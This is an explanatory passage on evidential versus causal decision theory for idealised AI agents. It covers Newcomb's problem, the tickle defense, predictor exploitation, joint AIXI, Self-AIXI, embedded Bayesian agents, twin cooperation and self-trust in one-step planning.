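In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's information is about the agent itself. Suppose the agent plays many rounds, sometimes taking one box and sometimes both, and the predictor correctly foresees 99% of its choices of each kind. The agent's own records then contain the same correlation as everyone else's:

| | Conditioning on other people's records | Conditioning on the agent's own records | Intervening, with an even prior |
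|---|---|---|---|
| Prize is in the chosen box | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opaque box is full, given one-boxing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

(If the agent chose by flipping a coin that the predictor couldn't foresee, the correlation would be missing from its records too.)

The frog example therefore gives no reason to take both boxes. It shows that statistics about others can mislead someone who acts for different reasons. A causal decision theorist can still object to using the 0.99 figure when choosing, but since the figure is accurate, her objection has to be that the choice can't affect the box.

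### The tickle defense

Defenders of EDT use a similar argument about self-knowledge to answer the smoking lesion problem. If a lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, they can notice this desire, or "tickle", before deciding whether to smoke. The desire is already evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence.

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a general version. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, states it as

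P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

where S is the hidden fact, A the action and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells argued that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through T. An agent that knows T therefore learns nothing more about S from its action, and EDT agrees with CDT.

The defense works for toxoplasmosis if the parasite acts through an urge to pet cats. Suppose that 7/8 of infected agents have the urge and 1/8 of healthy ones do. Infected or not, agents with the urge pet the kitten 90% of the time and agents without it 10% of the time. This reproduces the usual petting rates of 0.8 and 0.2. An EDT agent that knows whether it has the urge then gets these values:

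| | Urge | No urge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of infection | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Pet | −7.75 | −0.25 |
| Don't pet | −8.75 | −1.25 |

It pets the kitten either way. Everitt and colleagues' evidential agents leave the kitten alone because no percept in their model reveals the urge.

Sjölander similarly argues that the smoking lesion can't affect who smokes if everyone follows CDT or EDT and the lesion changes neither their decision theory nor their beliefs. The correlation between smoking and cancer must then come from people who decide in some other way. An EDT agent that applies this correlation to itself makes the same mistake as the imitator.

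### A lesion that changes the decision rule

*When to take one box, when to take two* suggests that the tickle defense may be an after-the-fact attempt to keep causality out of the explanation. It also describes a case where the lesion causes no tickle. Everyone has the same desire to smoke and knows the same facts, but the lesion makes people more likely to adopt a decision rule that favors smoking, such as CDT. The decision is then the first sign of the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend not smoking.

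Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd. A realistic lesion would also increase smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT give those people the same advice. Eells thought that a common cause could not change which rule a rational person uses. The paper replies that everyone in the story may know about the correlation, and that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows careful people can hold on to a mistaken rule for decades.

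It concludes that one should smoke in this case too. If rational people got cancer more often than irrational ones, that would hardly be a reason to decide irrationally. An evidentialist might answer that the tickle defense applies again if the agent can inspect its own decision rule. This is more plausible for a program that can read its code than for a person.

### Can self-knowledge make EDT take both boxes?

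Eells thought that his argument also led EDT to two-box in Newcomb's problem. It does if the predictor relies only on motives that the agent can observe in itself. An agent that knows those motives already has all the predictor's evidence, so its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the box.

However, a predictor may detect something that the agent can't. Even when the predictor uses only crude statistics, an agent's private knowledge doesn't necessarily remove the correlation. *When to take one box, when to take two* gives an example in which a predictor is right 70% of the time and each participant knows privately whether she has a trait that 20% of people share. Participants with the trait should expect the predictor to be right about them 56% of the time, and the rest should expect about 73%. Both figures are well above the 50.05% at which EDT switches to one-boxing.

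*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers a reliable predictor who tells an agent that either it has the lesion and will smoke, or it doesn't have the lesion and won't smoke. Because the correlation is perfect, an EDT agent will refuse to smoke however well it knows its own desires.

Some philosophers look for the missing self-knowledge in deliberation. Skyrms modeled an agent that keeps revising the probability that it will take both boxes, raising it whenever two-boxing looks better and lowering it whenever one-boxing does. Others have used such models against the tickle defense. But Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that an agent that deliberates in a suitable way can break the correlation by examining its own beliefs and desires, so an agent following EDT would take both boxes.

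Khan shows that in Newcomb's problem this result doesn't depend on exactly how the correlation fades. It does depend on this in a version of Death in Damascus where fleeing carries a small penalty, so the method doesn't generally reconcile the two theories. It is also unclear why the correlation should fade if the predictor has forecast the outcome of the deliberation. An agent that knows its final decision learns nothing more by carrying it out, but the decision itself was still evidence about what the box contains.

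### Paying for good news

An EDT agent with good self-knowledge could therefore pet the kitten and still take one box, the choices Everitt and colleagues favor. But accurate predictors can exploit such an agent.

Benya_Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, accepts that an AI which knows its own utility function would handle the smoking lesion correctly, but offers a different example. An EDT agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who can predict the agent's actions finds out whether there is a scandal. She emails the agent to ask for 100 million dollars in either of two cases: there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. The email explains this procedure.

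Given that the agent has received the email and pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. If the predictions are always right, agents that would pay lose $100.2 million on average, and agents that would refuse lose $0.6 million.

In a comment on the post, Abram Demski considers whether the tickle defense could help. The agent might reason that it already knows it will pay, so refusing would tell it nothing about the scandal. He finds this implausible because an agent that supposes it will refuse would probably also suppose the researcher had foreseen this. He adds that an EDT agent that learned of the scheme in advance would block the researcher's emails, much as the evidential agents in Newcomb's problem prefer not to look into the box.

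## Universal agents that predict their own actions

An evidential agent needs probabilities for its own actions. In the examples so far, the modeler supplied these probabilities, such as a 99% chance of one-boxing if the box is full. A universal agent could instead learn them by predicting its actions along with its percepts. Several variants of AIXI do this. Some reason evidentially and others causally, depending on whether their prior beliefs connect the agent with its environment.

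### Joint AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that read actions and output percepts. Wyeth and Hutter replace them with programs that output the whole history, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, including both actions and percepts. The weighted average of all these programs is a joint distribution M over histories.

To plan, the agent needs the probability of each percept for a given action. It gets this by dividing the probability of the action and percept together by the probability of the action alone:

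M(e|h,a) = M(h,a,e) / M(h,a)

The division is always possible because M gives every finite history a positive probability. Multiplying these ratios over all steps gives an action-conditioned environment model. Joint AIXI is the agent that plans optimally with this model, as AIXI does with its own mixture.

In the two-button example, where the box's builder gave the agent a leaning toward the better button, the joint probability of pressing red and getting paid is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.39. The evidential agent divides this by 0.5, the probability of pressing red, and predicts a 0.78 probability of getting paid if it presses red.

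If λ (lambda) is a hypothesis about whole histories, the conversion can also be written as

M(e|h,a) = Σ w(λ|h,a) λ(e|h,a), where w(λ|h,a) = w(λ) λ(h,a) / M(h,a)

In joint AIXI, the action under consideration affects the weights, which it never does in AIXI. When the agent considers pressing red, hypotheses that gave that action a high probability gain weight. This makes joint AIXI a form of SAEDT, which conditions on the next action at each step. (The formula for the weights in Wyeth and Hutter's paper omits the prior weight w(λ).)

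### Independent beliefs about policy and environment

An agent can predict its own actions without being evidential. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI. It has a mixture ξ of environments, which it updates on its percepts, and a separate mixture ζ of policies it might be following, which it updates on its actions.

This is the same as having a joint prior in which the weight of each pair of policy π and environment ν is the product w(π)w(ν). Write π(h,a) for the probability that the policy gives to the actions through a, and ν(h,a,e) for the probability that the environment gives to the percepts through e. Then

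M(h,a,e) = Σ w(π) w(ν) π(h,a) ν(h,a,e) = ζ(h,a) ξ(h,a,e)

M(e|h,a) = ζ(h,a) ξ(h,a,e) / (ζ(h,a) ξ(h)) = ξ(e|h,a)

The policy factor cancels, which leaves AIXI's causal prediction. In the box example, independence gives each of the four combinations of leaning and box type a probability of 0.25. Pressing red then raises the probability of a leaning toward red from 0.5 to 0.8 but doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the box, so red still has a 0.6 chance of paying.

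The posterior weights are also products, so the two sets of beliefs stay independent no matter how much the agent experiences. Self-AIXI can therefore learn a great deal about itself without ever treating its choice as evidence about how the world works.

### An environment that copies the action

Joint AIXI has to learn about its environment from a model that also predicts the agent's actions, and this learning can fail even in very simple cases. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the only percept is a reward equal to the action, a pattern that a person would soon notice.

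Using an earlier theorem about sequence prediction, Wyeth and Hutter prove that there is an infinite sequence of actions for which the probability M gives the correct percept falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely many times. The probability M gives the whole sequence of percepts therefore approaches zero as the history grows. If the fixed number were 0.9, for example, that probability would be at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, after fifty such drops.

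AIXI's mixture can't predict this badly. It includes the copying environment as a hypothesis, so it never gives the correct percepts a probability below that hypothesis's prior weight. One model dominates another if its probabilities never fall below some fixed fraction of the other's. Joint AIXI's environment model therefore does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's model doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either.

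They also prove that a normalized version of M, which rescales the probabilities of the next symbol to add up to one, learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether it also learns random environments is an open problem, but they think it unlikely.

Before normalization, M assigns some probability to programs that never produce another symbol. Suppose it gives the correct percept a probability of 0.7, the wrong one 0.001, and no further percept 0.299. Normalizing raises the probability of the correct percept to 0.7/0.701, or about 0.999. Since the normalized version always learns to predict the copying environment, the two results together imply that M's lasting error comes from the probability it assigns to the history ending, not from the probability it assigns to the wrong reward.

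The theorem shows that bad, adversarial action sequences exist, but not that any sensible agent would produce one. A bad sequence can't be computable, because M would learn a computable history. In the copying environment, for instance, an agent that always took action 1 would get the most reward and would also be easy to predict. But joint AIXI's actions aren't guaranteed to be computable, so this argument doesn't rule out that it would produce a bad sequence. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it ever would, or whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

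### A mixture that dominates both

Joint AIXI averages its hypotheses and then converts the average into an environment model. One can instead convert each hypothesis separately and then average the resulting environment models. For the two hypotheses about the box, this gives red a 0.6 chance of paying, because the conversion removes the action probabilities before the averaging. The weights then change only with percepts, as in AIXI.

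With all programs included, however, the new mixture also covers the evidential prediction. The class contains M, which converts to joint AIXI's environment model. It also contains AIXI's mixture combined with any computable policy, which converts back to AIXI's mixture. The new mixture therefore gives both models positive weight and dominates them.

Wyeth and Hutter comment that this mixture seems to give weight to both CDT and EDT while judging them by CDT's standards. In the box example, if the agent presses red and gets paid, the evidential model gains weight relative to the causal one by a factor of 0.78/0.6 = 1.3. The relative weights thus change according to how well each model predicts percepts, not how well it predicts actions. Wyeth and Hutter discuss the mixture only in an aside and don't analyze an agent that uses it.

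### Universes that contain the agent

Joint AIXI's learning problems arise partly because its hypothesis class doesn't include the process that generates its actions. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers queries about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that call the same oracle. If the hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle, the class can contain the agent itself.

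Meulemans and colleagues use this tool, and an alternative of their own, to build what they call embedded Bayesian agents. Each hypothesis is a universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and may contain other agents. The agent updates the universes' weights twice per step, once on its action and once on its percept. When it plans optimally, it follows SAEDT, as joint AIXI does.

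If the class includes the agent's actual universe, then with probability one the agent's predictions of both its actions and its percepts converge to the truth. Because its self-model comes to describe its own behavior, the agent has some protection against self-delusion, in which an imitator mistakes its own choices for an expert's.

As with AIXI, the guarantee covers only what actually happens, so an agent may never correct a false belief that unusual actions would bring disaster. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in their general setting, any combination of deterministic policies can look optimal to the agents following them, given some set of beliefs that their experience never contradicts.

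### Why a simplicity prior connects them

An embedded agent would act just like a causal one if its beliefs about its policy were independent of its beliefs about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favoring simple universes can't have this independence, because a universe takes less code to describe if the agent and its environment share parts.

Suppose the agent's program is 500 bits long and another player's program is also 500 bits long. If the programs are unrelated, describing both takes about 1,000 bits. If they are identical, the description needs the program only once, plus perhaps 20 bits to say that it runs in two places. Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection between a policy π and an environment ν by

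log₂ [w(π,ν) / (w(π) w(ν))]

which is zero if the two are independent. In this example it is roughly 500 + 500 − 520 = 480 bits. They prove that for any choice of programming language, some pairs of policy and environment have an arbitrarily strong connection by this measure.

Such similarities are common outside mathematics too. Several AI systems may come from the same base model, related organisms share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to a problem. An agent that accounts for these similarities can use its knowledge of itself to predict others in situations where it has never seen them act.

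The theorem does not determine how strong the connection is for a particular agent in a particular situation, and a strong connection does not guarantee better predictions. A standard bound limits total prediction error to 520 bits with the connected prior and 1,000 bits with independent priors, but these are only upper limits. Meulemans and colleagues give cases where the predictions are identical despite a strong connection.

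Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, the joint mixture and Self-AIXI's pair of separate mixtures give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, because each can represent the other's predictions. In particular, Self-AIXI's class includes an environment with exactly the joint mixture's percept probabilities. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and that an agent with joint beliefs can learn that it is not.

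The two results are compatible because Wyeth compares the probabilities of histories, while Meulemans and colleagues compare the weights of pairs. But a constant factor can be large. If it is a million, Self-AIXI may need about twenty bits of evidence to overcome it, which it won't get before a one-shot decision such as Newcomb's problem.

### Cooperating with a twin

The prisoner's dilemma against a twin shows how these beliefs affect behavior. In the version used by Meulemans and colleagues, the players choose at the same time. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

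Suppose the agent thinks with probability c that the other player is an exact copy. Otherwise, the other player cooperates with probability q, whatever the agent does. An evidential agent values its options at

- cooperating: 2c + 2(1 − c)q
- defecting: 1 + 2(1 − c)q

It cooperates if c is above 0.5, regardless of q. An agent that treats its action as an intervention holds the probability of the other player's cooperation fixed, so defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating.

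The agent doesn't need to start with this much confidence. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated game in which the players care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation. Each player starts with some probability c₀ that the other is a copy, and otherwise thinks that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior as its own. If d is the probability that a policy from this prior would have defected in every round so far, then after a run of mutual defection

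c = c₀ / (c₀ + (1 − c₀)d)

For example, let c₀ be 0.1. Suppose that 2% of the prior weight is on policies that would go on defecting forever, and that half of the rest would switch to cooperating in each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection | d | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.30 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.44 | Defect |
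| 4 | 0.081 | 0.58 | Cooperate |

If the players are copies, both switch to cooperating in the fifth round and continue to cooperate. If the other player isn't a copy and defects in that round, the agent gets 0 instead of 1, learns that the other player isn't a copy, and returns to defecting. If c₀ were below about 0.02, two copies would defect forever.

An agent with causal predictions can also learn to cooperate in this game. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent a hypothesis that the environment copies its action, and it then cooperates under the same condition on the prior. This hypothesis is the prisoner's dilemma version of a matching program in Newcomb's problem. The agent cooperates because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other player's choice.

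Meulemans and colleagues consider a high prior weight harder to justify for the hypothesis that the other player copies the agent's action than for the hypothesis that the two agents are identical. Whether it is harder depends on what else the agent has seen. If its percepts contain only the other player's moves and its own rewards, a rule that copies the action is very simple, and Wyeth and Hutter call their copying environment the simplest possible one. If the agent also knows that the other player is a separate computer in another room, the copying rule needs an exception to ordinary physics that a shared program doesn't need.

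### Planning one step ahead

Joint AIXI plans its later actions as well as its next one. An agent with a self-model can instead choose only its next action and predict the later ones. Self-AIXI does this, rating each action by the total reward it expects if its later actions come from its policy mixture ζ.

The agent can still account for distant consequences, because its predictions can extend far into the future. It picks an action at least as good as the one it expected itself to take, and its self-model learns to expect such improvements, so its later choices build on better predictions. Game-playing programs such as MuZero similarly train a policy to predict the results of their own planning.

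Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI mainly because an agent that plans exhaustively wastes computation by planning again after every percept. They compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

Wyeth prefers one-step planning for a different reason: it doesn't assume the agent will control its later actions. It therefore suits the cleanup robot that misbehaves in radioactive rooms.

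### A swimmer who does not trust itself

The drawback is that an agent may distrust itself without good reason. Wyeth illustrates this with an example he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor. An agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to get from one island to another, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown.

Let staying be worth 0, reaching the other island 10 and drowning −100. If the agent expects to swim with probability p after jumping in, then jumping is worth

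10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

It therefore jumps only if p is above about 0.91. At p = 0.9, jumping is worth −1, so the agent stays where it is and never finds out that it would certainly choose to swim once in the water. An agent that plans both steps sees that swimming will be the better choice, so it jumps.

One-step planning can also do better with the same figures. Suppose something overrides the agent's choices in the water and makes it sink 10% of the time. Then p = 0.9 is accurate, and the one-step planner is right to stay. An agent that plans both steps assumes it will be able to swim, so it jumps and loses 1 unit on average.

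Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class of policies it considers, which a reflective oracle makes possible. The second is that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that trying an unusual action doesn't lead to situations where its predicted behavior is much further from optimal than usual. The swimmer violates the second assumption, since its predicted behavior is much worse in the water than on land.

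Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI would meet the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by constructing, for any fixed number of planning steps, a computable environment and a universal prior for which the agent never converges to optimal planning, even though its class contains the true universe. The swimmer would get into the water if it planned two steps ahead, but no fixed number of steps solves every problem of this kind.

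### A broken theorem about self-trust

In a July 2025 post, Wyeth tried to show that a one-step planner needs only to trust itself in order to perform well. According to the theorem, an agent with joint beliefs about its actions and a deterministic environment should perform close to optimally if it is almost certain of the true environment and almost certain that it will keep choosing actions by its current rule. For example, a swimmer who expects to keep choosing the action they rate highest should expect to swim.

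Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent's estimate of each action's value is never much below the true value, but the agent can underestimate actions it doesn't take.

The swimmer shows how this can happen. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to following its rule and 1% to acting at random. If the rule says to stay, only a random agent would jump. Conditional on jumping, the swimmer therefore expects to act at random and swim with probability 0.5, which makes jumping worth −45. So it stays, as the rule says. The agent that goes left because it thinks only a damaged agent would go right makes the same mistake. Being 99.99% sure of its rule would not help the swimmer, because jumping would still rule out the hypothesis that it follows the rule.

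If the rule is to jump, the agent's beliefs are equally consistent. Jumping is then good evidence that the agent is following the rule, so it assigns probability 0.997 to swimming and values jumping at about 9.7. Self-trust alone doesn't determine which of the two rules the agent ends up with.

Wyeth doesn't think the theorem is true as stated, but he suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair it. In the swimmer's case, such an oracle would presumably have to select the rule to jump.

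The calculation also changes if the agent doesn't count the jump as evidence about which rule it follows. It then expects to swim with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, values jumping at 9.45, and jumps. Wyeth notes that the Self-AIXI paper is inconsistent about whether the agent should treat the action it is considering as evidence about its policy. The choice between causal and evidential reasoning therefore still matters in the agent's model of itself, even when its beliefs about the environment are independent of its policy.

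Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the number of planning steps grow without limit. They prove that such agents approach optimal planning relative to their own beliefs, without the off-policy condition. Their approach gives up one-step planning, so it doesn't repair Wyeth's theorem. As the number of steps grows, the agent plans more of its future as if it will be in control, which is a mistake for a robot in a radioactive room.
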